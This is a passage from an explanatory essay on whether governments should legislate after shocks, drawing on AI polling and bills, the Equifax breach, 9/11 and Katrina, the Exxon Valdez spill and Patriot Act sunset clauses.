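Public concern often doesn't lead to legislation. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Members of Congress have introduced bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act, but Congress hasn't passed them. President Trump has opposed a slowdown in AI development because it might help China. Fewer than half of Americans consider competition with China very or extremely important, according to Fortune.

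Politicians may feel able to wait because voters who are unhappy about AI have no obvious way to punish anyone for it at an election. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party was better at handling it.

In the Equifax data breach of 2017, hackers stole personal information about some 147 million Americans from a credit agency. The breach killed nobody but exposed nearly half the country to identity theft. Congress held hearings and in 2018 made it free to freeze a credit file, but it passed no general law on data security. Companies and privacy campaigners could not agree on what such a law should require.

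Legislators can also act without a disaster. In 2025, California set its threshold of $1 billion in property damage before any AI incident had clearly come close to it.

### Should governments make policy after a shock?

The main objection to acting after a shock is that governments prepare for a repeat of it and neglect other dangers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials concentrated on terrorism. Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises research that found this focus weakened the government's ability to manage natural disasters, as became clear during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The shift mattered more than the division of responsibility between federal, state and local government, which many people had blamed.

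Governments can also choose the right problem but spend too little on part of it. Scientific American's *We Need to Educate the Public about Dirty Bombs*, an opinion article, criticizes governments for spending hundreds of millions of dollars on preventing an attack and almost nothing on reducing the fear it would cause. It proposes a campaign involving doctors, faith leaders and even film plots. Some imbalance is reasonable, because preventing an attack also prevents the fear. Information campaigns may achieve little too, since most people in Britain and Israel didn't remember the emergency booklets their governments had sent them. Still, if fear causes most of the harm, it would be worth spending a small fraction of the prevention budget to find out how to reduce it.

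However, a shock may be the only thing that gets a neglected problem onto the agenda. If Congress had waited for anger over the Exxon Valdez spill to fade, it would probably have kept arguing instead of passing the Oil Pollution Act. The Act required tankers to have double hulls, which engineers had recommended for years, and tanker spills in US waters fell sharply over the following decades. Spills also fell elsewhere, so the Act doesn't explain the whole decline, but other countries adopted similar hull rules partly because the United States had gone first.

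Probability neglect makes people overreact to a vivid event, but they may have given the danger too little attention before it. A law that looks like an overreaction may therefore bring policy closer to what it should have been already. The best way to tell is to ask whether the measure would have been worth adopting the day before the event, and how much the event should have changed that judgement.

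Governments can try to reduce the risk of error by giving emergency rules an expiry date, so that legislators have to reconsider them once investigators know what happened. The results have been mixed. In 2001 Congress set 16 provisions of the Patriot Act, a counter-terrorism law, to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it repeatedly renewed the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Few politicians wanted to risk letting a security measure lapse shortly before another attack.
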